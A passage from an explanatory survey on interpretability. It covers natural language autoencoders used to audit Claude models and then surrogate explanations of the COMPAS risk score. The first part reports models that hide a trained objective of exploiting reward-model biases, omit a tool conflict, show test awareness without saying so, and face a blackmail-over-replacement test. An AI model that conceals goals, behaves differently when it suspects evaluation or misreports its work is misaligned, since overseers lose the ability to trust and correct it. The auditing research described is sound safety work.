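The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions in English. But the summaries are one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

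An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Covering a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is therefore impractical, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One English prompt that mentioned vodka received a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

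The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, which suggested that some training examples might have paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data. The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, but they gave the researchers something specific to look for.

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that a feature for numbers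 ending in 91, already active when the model read the problem, had outweighed one for the tool's answer.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but is much weaker evidence about deception, which would matter most to a safety auditor.

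### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

Anthropic also used the NLA to look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested but didn't say so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

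To measure this systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. A grading model checked the descriptions for references to being tested, and one reference was enough to count the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

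By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never stated that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations the figure was below 1%.

The absolute percentages don't mean much, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would make about 5% of transcripts count as aware. In a control set of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also undercounted awareness in the blackmail test, where it found awareness less often than the model openly stated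 it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers therefore made three changes that should raise or lower that suspicion, and checked whether the measure of suspicion changed as expected.

| Change | Expected awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use evaluations instead of real conversations | Higher | Higher on many evaluations |
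| Steer the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite the prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 evaluations, with several differences too small to be clear |

The pattern held even when the model almost never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA can detect awareness that the model doesn't state, but that its results are useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

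In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state distinguishes evaluations from real use, but they argue that the experiments don't show this state is a belief about being tested. A state that recorded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way.

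Steering may not answer this objection, even though the researchers calculated the steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. They added the vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the verbaliser may simply have described what they added. This would show that it can read the idea of a test from an activation, but not that the model had the idea in the original transcripts.

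### Auditing a model that exploits reward-model biases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a model organism from an earlier Anthropic study. It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Dietz and colleagues tested their self-reporting adapters on similar organisms, as did Shenoy and colleagues with theirs.

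The organism first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a version from Llama 3.3 70B. It also exploited biases left out of the later training, which suggests it had learned a general objective as well as particular habits.

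The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the earlier study. To succeed, the agent had to show in its report that the audited model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study or by finding internal evidence that the model connected its own behaviour with such biases. Listing odd behaviours was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 hand-graded examples.

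Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the response and applied the NLA to it. Some of the NLA's outputs then described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

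The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining text. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the later training data mostly searched that and did worse. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found in any of these audits, so its main benefit was connecting a behaviour to its cause.

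Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The one the researchers used had features for individual biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. They had trained it on ordinary text, and a sparse autoencoder can only represent concepts that appear often enough in its training text. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one that wasn't.

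The NLA's training text also excluded the invented documents, but the NLA still had an advantage in the comparison because its verbaliser began as a copy of the organism and had therefore already learned about the Oxford study. The descriptions may have come partly from the verbaliser's memory. The activation must have mattered too, because NLAs trained on a later layer also began as copies of the organism, yet they mentioned particular biases but not reward models. For an auditor, information from a suspect model's memory is useful whether it comes from the activation or the verbaliser. But these researchers knew which layer to read, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there.

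Sheshadri and colleagues' replication suggests that sparse autoencoders can be of some use for this kind of model. In an autoencoder trained only on ordinary conversations, they found a feature that activated whenever the model exploited any of several biases, and also when it read the invented documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical subjects, including chemistry and AI. They were unsure whether an auditor who didn't know the answer would have understood what the feature meant.

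### False descriptions that reconstruct well

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA referred to a particular chronicle when given a passage about Korean historical records that never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a worse pattern when they trained NLAs for three open models, with the share of unsupported claims rising as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. An unsupported claim could still describe something the model had computed, so not all of these are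 necessarily errors.

Lek and colleagues found that during the same training, the descriptions became more useful to a judging model that had to distinguish similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The training had evidently added both real information and invented details.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment showing that an NLA's reconstruction score (FVE) depends little on whether its statements are true. Researchers trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After the initial training, the first NLA had an FVE of 0.61 and the second 0.33. By the end of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second NLA's statements were implausible given the text.

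The ordinary NLA was a weak baseline, since its share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did considerably better, with about 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often the Opus 4.6 NLA is wrong, but it shows that a bad NLA can still get a good score.

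Reinforcement learning removed statements that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers ended every initial summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. False statements can survive because they may still carry information, since the reconstructor can learn which errors tend to go with which texts. A few true details may also be enough for reconstruction. Even Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an NLA that started from only the part of each summary about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

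### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score, and replacing it with a false explanation would change the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

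In an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model was using the Texas feature to find the capital, the replacement should have changed the answer in this way, so the experiment could have proved that explanation wrong.

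Denamganaï makes a related argument mathematically. Take an NLA and choose any reversible rule *f* for rewriting its descriptions, such as swapping "test" and "real conversation" everywhere. Let the new verbaliser write *f*(*z*) instead of *z*, and let the new reconstructor undo the swap before doing its usual work. Its output is then

AR(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

The reconstructions don't change, so neither do the loss and the FVE. But a person reading the new descriptions would believe that the model thinks it is being tested when the original description indicated the opposite. Starting from English summaries makes such a swap unlikely in practice, though the score alone cannot rule it out.

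To measure what readers can learn from real descriptions, Denamganaï used a text generator to write a true account of each of about 95 conversations, and to edit it into false ones that differed in one or two claims. The reader had to rank the true account first. Some accounts are easy to guess without any evidence, so the score is the share of the gap between that starting point and a perfect ranking that the evidence closes:

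gain = (ranking score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

A language model trying to tell true accounts from false ones gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B when it read the NLA's descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for matching an account to the right conversation, where methods based on the Qwen NLA gained 58% to 74%. So they identified the conversation fairly well but often lacked the details needed to tell a true account from a false one.

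An auditor could usually just read the conversation, so Denamganaï also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal something the conversation doesn't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and people reading the descriptions had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little about its effect from them. The models were small, so a better NLA for a stronger model might reveal more.

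### Private codes

A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together might also develop a private code, in which words carry information that an outside reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the FVE much, so the information was probably not hidden in the exact wording.

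*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims instead. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and changed them one at a time to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, though this figure is a lower bound because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depended on the general subject.

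Dingeto then trained small NLAs on invented stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser used false words that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, true claims kept their effect on the reconstruction but the false words lost most of theirs, which implies that the false words had a meaning specific to the original pair.

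Paraphrasing might not reveal a code like this. If the verbaliser writes "king" whenever the story is about a merchant, a French translation will still contain a word for "king", and the reconstructor may still decode it as "merchant". Substituting an independent reconstructor is a better test. Denamganaï tried this on real NLAs and found signs of a private code for Gemma but not for Qwen. Readers failed to recognise true accounts for both models, so the code didn't explain that failure.

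### Checking a description

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes rather than their details. In the Korean example, the description got the subject right but named the wrong chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true.

They also deleted claims one by one to see which mattered for reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, so reconstruction may depend on how closely a claim relates to the text rather than whether it is true. All these checks used claims about the text, and nobody knows whether claims about the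 model's reasoning follow the same pattern.

A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line suggested the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the words about rabbits to words about mice, and had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations. They steered the model with the difference between these activations, and it switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

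This could have happened because the edit introduced the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description to refer to a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward, odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector. The original behaviour was fragile, and it didn't appear when they used Anthropic's public interface.

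Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influenced the answer, but point out that it could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They still recommend using such edits routinely. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, the auditor should treat the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

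There is also good evidence that descriptions depend on what is in the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four open models, the descriptions named the expected word (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A verbaliser that ignored its input and wrote plausible text couldn't do this. But naming a concept is a form of identification, so the result doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's main objection.

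Anthropic also tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. It used the training data in the language-switching case and the attribution graph in the arithmetic case. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are available for ordinary faults but not for the problems NLAs are most needed for, such as strategic deception in a model nobody has deliberately trained to deceive. They suggest that auditors publish the error rate for claims they can check and assume the rate is at least as high for claims they can't.

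### Attempts to make descriptions more accurate

Other researchers have tried to improve the descriptions themselves. Lek and colleagues replaced the single rebuilt activation with a model of all the activations that fit a description. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead trained a model to recover the source text from an activation, and used a separate question-answering model to check the result. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail.

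Dingeto proposes training the model under study to keep chosen information easy for a linear probe to read. In a model with 160 million parameters, a probe then ranked an NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. The method covers only information that developers choose in advance, and it can show that the model stores this information but not that the model uses it.

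In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made several changes to an NLA for Qwen3-8B. The verbaliser received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 training steps, a judging model also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

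Some tests of the NLA resemble real audits but have known answers. In one, the NLA's descriptions had to reveal facts about a text's author, such as their native language. Qwen3-8B guessed these facts more accurately from the descriptions than from the text, which suggests that its activations contained knowledge it couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so this test would be less useful for the strongest models.

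In another test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint. The researchers also asked each question without the hint, so they knew whether it had caused a wrong answer. The improved NLA did better than the original on most tests, but not on this one. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. This fits *Would this change your answer?*, which found that NLAs and several other tools didn't help predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

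More training did not always help either. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving. For example, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace this information with something that contributes more to reconstruction.

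The extra reward for accuracy has a similar limit, because the judging model compared claims only with the text and several possible continuations of it. It couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so those claims earned no reward and no penalty.

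## Approximate explanations of criminal risk scores

An NLA compresses a model's internal activity into English. Another common way to explain a model is to build a simpler one that imitates it and read that instead. COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a useful test of this approach. Its formula is secret, and outsiders have repeatedly tried to work out what it relies on.

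Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that sells COMPAS, calculates the score from criminal records and a questionnaire. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

### Inferring dependence on race from a regression

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk.

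That difference doesn't show that the score depends on race, because the two groups might differ in other ways. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether a defendant's score was above "low" from race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The regression serves as a surrogate model for COMPAS.

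The weight on being Black was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477 = 1.61. ProPublica summarised this as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. The 45% matches the regression's prediction for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 charged with a felony who has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is White and 25.9% if he is Black. If he has ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only 10%.

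Northpointe disputed the results. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply in a journal published by the US courts, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

### How age can look like race

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that ProPublica made a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age. An earlier version of the paper (2018) describes the assumption as a straight-line relationship, but ProPublica's published table shows three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The 2020 version says only that ProPublica assumed a specific form for the relationship. The objection still applies to bands, because a regression that uses them treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age.

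Suppose a secret formula labels everyone under 30 and nobody else higher-risk, and that 200 defendants all fall in the middle band.

| | Aged 26 | Aged 40 | Labelled higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black defendants | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 100 White defendants | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The formula ignores race, and race would add nothing to a regression that used exact ages. But a regression that uses only race and age band can't account for age differences within a band, so it attributes the whole gap in scores to race. Its weight on being Black is 1.69, more than three times ProPublica's figure.

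In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants, so the error could be real, but its size is harder to establish. In ProPublica's regression, being under 25 adds 1.308 relative to being 25 to 45, and being over 45 subtracts 1.356. If the average ages in the three bands were 22, 33 and 55, each year of age would account for about 0.12 between the first two bands and 0.06 between the last two. Black defendants would then have to be four to eight years younger than White defendants in the same band for age alone to produce a weight of 0.477. The overall gap in medians is six years, and the bands already account for part of it. On these rough figures, age probably explains some but not all of the result.

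Rudin and colleagues' second objection, which may matter more, is that ProPublica had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use that COMPAS also uses. If those answers differ between racial groups, a regression without them attributes their effect to race. One question asks how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Someone might well object to a score that depends on the answer, but that dependence would be a different finding from dependence on race itself.

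### Reconstructing part of the formula

Rudin and colleagues then tried to recover the effect of age without the missing answers. Their method works like this:

1. Assume that the score is a sum of separate terms, and that only age and age at first arrest can lower it.
2. Plot everyone's unrounded score against their age. At each age, the lowest score should belong to someone on a first arrest with nothing else to raise it.
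3. Trace the bottom edge of the plot, which shows the effect of age alone.
4. Subtract that effect from everyone's score.
5. Train models to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which age has a fixed weight, so the bottom edge should be straight, but it bends. The score there falls by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

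Adding race hardly improved the predictions of the remainder, with the best model's typical error falling from 0.520 to 0.506. The researchers concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

However, a small change in error can correspond to a sizeable effect. If two equally large racial groups differ by *d* points and race is unrelated to the other inputs, leaving race out adds *d*²/4 to the squared error. Here the squared error rises by 0.520² − 0.506² = 0.0144, which gives *d* = 0.24. For someone under 33, that is as large as the effect of a four-year difference in age. The difference between groups may not come from race itself, since the missing questionnaire answers could produce it. But the small rise in error doesn't show that race and everything associated with it are unimportant.

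Rudin and colleagues also found that the score seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), their later reply to critics, reports that they had counted charges, but Northpointe told them COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear. Northpointe also called the formula in its guide informal and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers take this as a sign that they were right about age.

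Both teams had only a list of past scores, which is less than black-box access. With black-box access, they could have changed a defendant's age while keeping everything else the same, and seen directly how the score changed.

### LIME and Shapley values

Most explanation methods assume that kind of access. One of the best known, LIME, explains a single decision. As Fleisher (2022) describes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, it makes many altered copies of an input, for example by changing the salary or debt in a loan application, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original:

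*g*\* = argmin over *g* of Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the original model, *g* is usually a weighted sum of features, *z* is an altered copy of the original input, and *π*(*z*) measures how close the two are. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

LIME approximates the model near one input, so its explanation depends on what counts as near. On the age curve above, a 25-year-old's score falls by 0.056 a year. A straight line from age 20 to age 60 falls by only 0.038 a year, so an explanation fitted over too wide a range would understate how much age matters for the 25-year-old.

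Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among the members of a team. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one output and the average output among the input features. The share for feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of features that come before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the output expected when only those features are known. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates these shares.

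The result depends on what the method assumes about features that haven't been revealed yet. In the example of 200 people, the average output is 0.5, counting a higher-risk label as 1. Suppose the method uses the link between race and age in the data. For a Black defendant aged 26, revealing race first raises the expected output to 0.7, while revealing it after age adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives race a share of (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1 and age a share of 0.4. If the method instead fills in unrevealed features at random from the whole group, race gets 0 and age gets 0.5.

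Both answers are correct Shapley values. The first measures how much each feature helps predict the output, and the second measures how much the formula uses each feature. An auditor who mistook the first for the second would conclude that a formula depends on race when it ignores race, the same wrong conclusion that the regression with age bands supported.

### What these explanations miss

Explanations like these have exposed faults. Fleisher recounts a case in which LIME showed that a classifier was using the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Snow is easy to recognise as a wrong clue once an explanation highlights it.

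In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial clues, then tested whether explanations would expose a clue to someone who didn't know about it. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for clues with no obvious location, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also suggested that a model relied on a clue when it did not. An auditor who already suspects a particular clue can usually test for it directly, so auditors need explanations mainly to find clues they don't suspect.

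*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. It applies to methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. The shares they assign to the features must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and when two models are added together, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in the two models. For models as flexible as most neural networks, such methods can do no better than guessing on questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

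A case with one feature shows why. Suppose a score is 6 at age 26 and 2 at the baseline age of 40. Age must get a share of 4, since it is the only feature. But its share would be 4 whether the score rises or falls between 26 and 27. These methods can still work despite the theorem, since a model may be smooth enough for the share to be a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has a precise question, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can answer it better.

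Surrogates' outputs also differ from those of the models they imitate. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. NLA descriptions poorly predicted how a model responds to a changed prompt. People can also manipulate explanations to make a model appear to rely on something other than what it uses.

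### Readable models, useful simplifications and direct tests

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin concluded from such problems that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched everywhere, people could use it in place of the model. Someone who relies on an explained black box therefore has to worry about errors in both the model and the explanation.

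The case is especially strong for criminal risk scores, where the complicated model seems to offer no advantage. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism (2018)* reports that a simple linear predictor was as accurate as COMPAS. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested their predictor on the same sample. But Rudin and colleagues cite several other studies with similar results. They also give an example of a one-sentence model, which predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend this rule, but anyone can see what is wrong with it.

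A readable model also lets people correct mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a man who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't show that it had affected his score. A judge who doesn't know how much weight a score gives to age also can't sensibly adjust the score for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

One reply is that readable models aren't always accurate enough. Fleisher notes that many developers think neural networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Readability also doesn't settle what is fair. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and its false positive rate was still about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones. Readability doesn't prevent clerical errors, either. In California,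 someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after being released. People also have to recognise a dangerous rule when they see it, as with the pneumonia model's asthma rule.

Other philosophers deny that an explanation has to be true in every respect. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that the aim should be understanding, which is possible even if the explanation is partly false. He draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls the useful fictions of science "felicitous falsehoods". Whether a simplification is good also depends on who needs it, since a parole officer doesn't need a computer scientist's expertise.

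Fleisher compares LIME with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules don't interact. The law is false, but learning it helps students understand gases better. The assumption keeps the law simple and indicates that interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Other models leave out things that do matter so that people can see one pattern clearly. For example, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. LIME similarly treats a neural network as a weighted sum, and gives a weight of zero to features that have little influence near the case being explained. Its inaccuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that it can't give understanding.

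Sullivan replies that a method can aim at this kind of simplification without achieving it. Physicists know when the gas law works. They can add terms for the interactions, see that these matter less at low pressure, and use another equation at high pressure. But users of LIME seldom know where its approximation becomes inaccurate. Fleisher argues only that there is no objection in principle to such explanations, and accepts that successful uses may be rare now. He adds that when people are owed a justification for a decision, it must be true. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of their low income, low income must actually have been the reason.

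Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, thinks that explanations of how a model works are the wrong place to look. People trust electrocardiogram machines and pacemakers without knowing how they work, because the devices have behaved well. On this view, trusting a model always means trusting it to do something in particular, which Shen calls a contract. A contract specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. The question is then how probable success is, given the evidence about the model's behaviour:

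P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging this. An explanation of a model might be untrustworthy, whereas a test result shows what the model did. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues supports this position, and so does the history of COMPAS, where a few hundred runs with altered ages could have settled a dispute that two teams of analysts could not.

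But tests can't catch a fault that the contract doesn't rule out. The model that treated asthma as protective would have passed tests based on a contract to predict deaths among pneumonia patients under their usual care. Shen acknowledges that some aims, such as ethical behaviour, are hard to state as something a computer can measure, and that readable models can help when a contract is incomplete. Shen recommends working harder to state the aims.

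The argument also relies on a model always giving the same output for the same input. That is a fair description of a risk score, but it is less reassuring for a language model, which may detect a test and behave differently during it.

### When a simplification is permissible

These positions conflict less than they seem, because a simplification can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Sullivan proposes judging a simplification first by its purpose. For example, a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution as spreading only five kilometres from roads but much further from farms. This saved computing time but overstated farms' share of the pollution. The gas law is also false, but unlike the nitrogen model, it isn't wrong about what people use it to decide.

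A simplification's error must also be measured in the cases where people will rely on it. Rudin and colleagues' best reconstruction of COMPAS is typically off by about 0.5 points, as much as a nine-year age difference changes a young defendant's score. The reconstruction could support the general statement that age matters more at 25 than at 55, but it could not show whether COMPAS had calculated a particular defendant's score correctly. An average can also mislead, because a surrogate that agrees with a model on 850 of 1,000 defendants might be wrong about 150 people scattered at random or about every member of a group of 150.

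Finally, whatever the simplification leaves out must be harmless. Sullivan describes two tests that a surrogate might have to pass. The first is that it gives the same outputs as the original model. The second is that removing the features it treats as irrelevant doesn't change the original model's decision. In the example of 200 defendants, a surrogate that labels every Black defendant higher risk and every White defendant lower risk is right 70% of the time. It fails the second test badly because it omits exact age, which determines every decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the second test to LIME or SHAP, but their sensitivity to small changes in the input suggests that they would not reliably pass it.

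The second test requires black-box access, so nobody outside Northpointe could have applied it to COMPAS. An outsider with only past scores can propose a stand-in but can't check whether what it leaves out matters. For decisions about someone's liberty, that is a strong reason to require either a readable model or the right to run a secret one.

### Felt trust and warranted trust

Developers often justify explanations as a way to build trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust (0.196 in the paper's table). Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies also varied widely, so the average may not describe any particular setting.

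Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so they show how much people felt they could trust a system but not whether it deserved that trust. Trust is warranted when the system does what people rely on it to do and their evidence gives them good reason to think so. In one study that Atf and Lewis describe, people trusted a carbon footprint calculator largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a company, had made it. The detailed explanations of its calculations made little difference.

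An explanation can make users feel more trust in a model while making their decisions worse. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases. Without explanations, its users accept 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 58 right answers and 22 wrong ones. They would probably report more trust on a questionnaire, but their correct decisions, counting right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, would fall from 70 (50 + 20) to 66 (58 + 8).

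A better study would measure how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. By this standard, a good explanation might reduce trust if it reveals a fault. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Rudin and other researchers, who write that readable models can create distrust as well as trust, and that they are valuable because they let people decide which is appropriate.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

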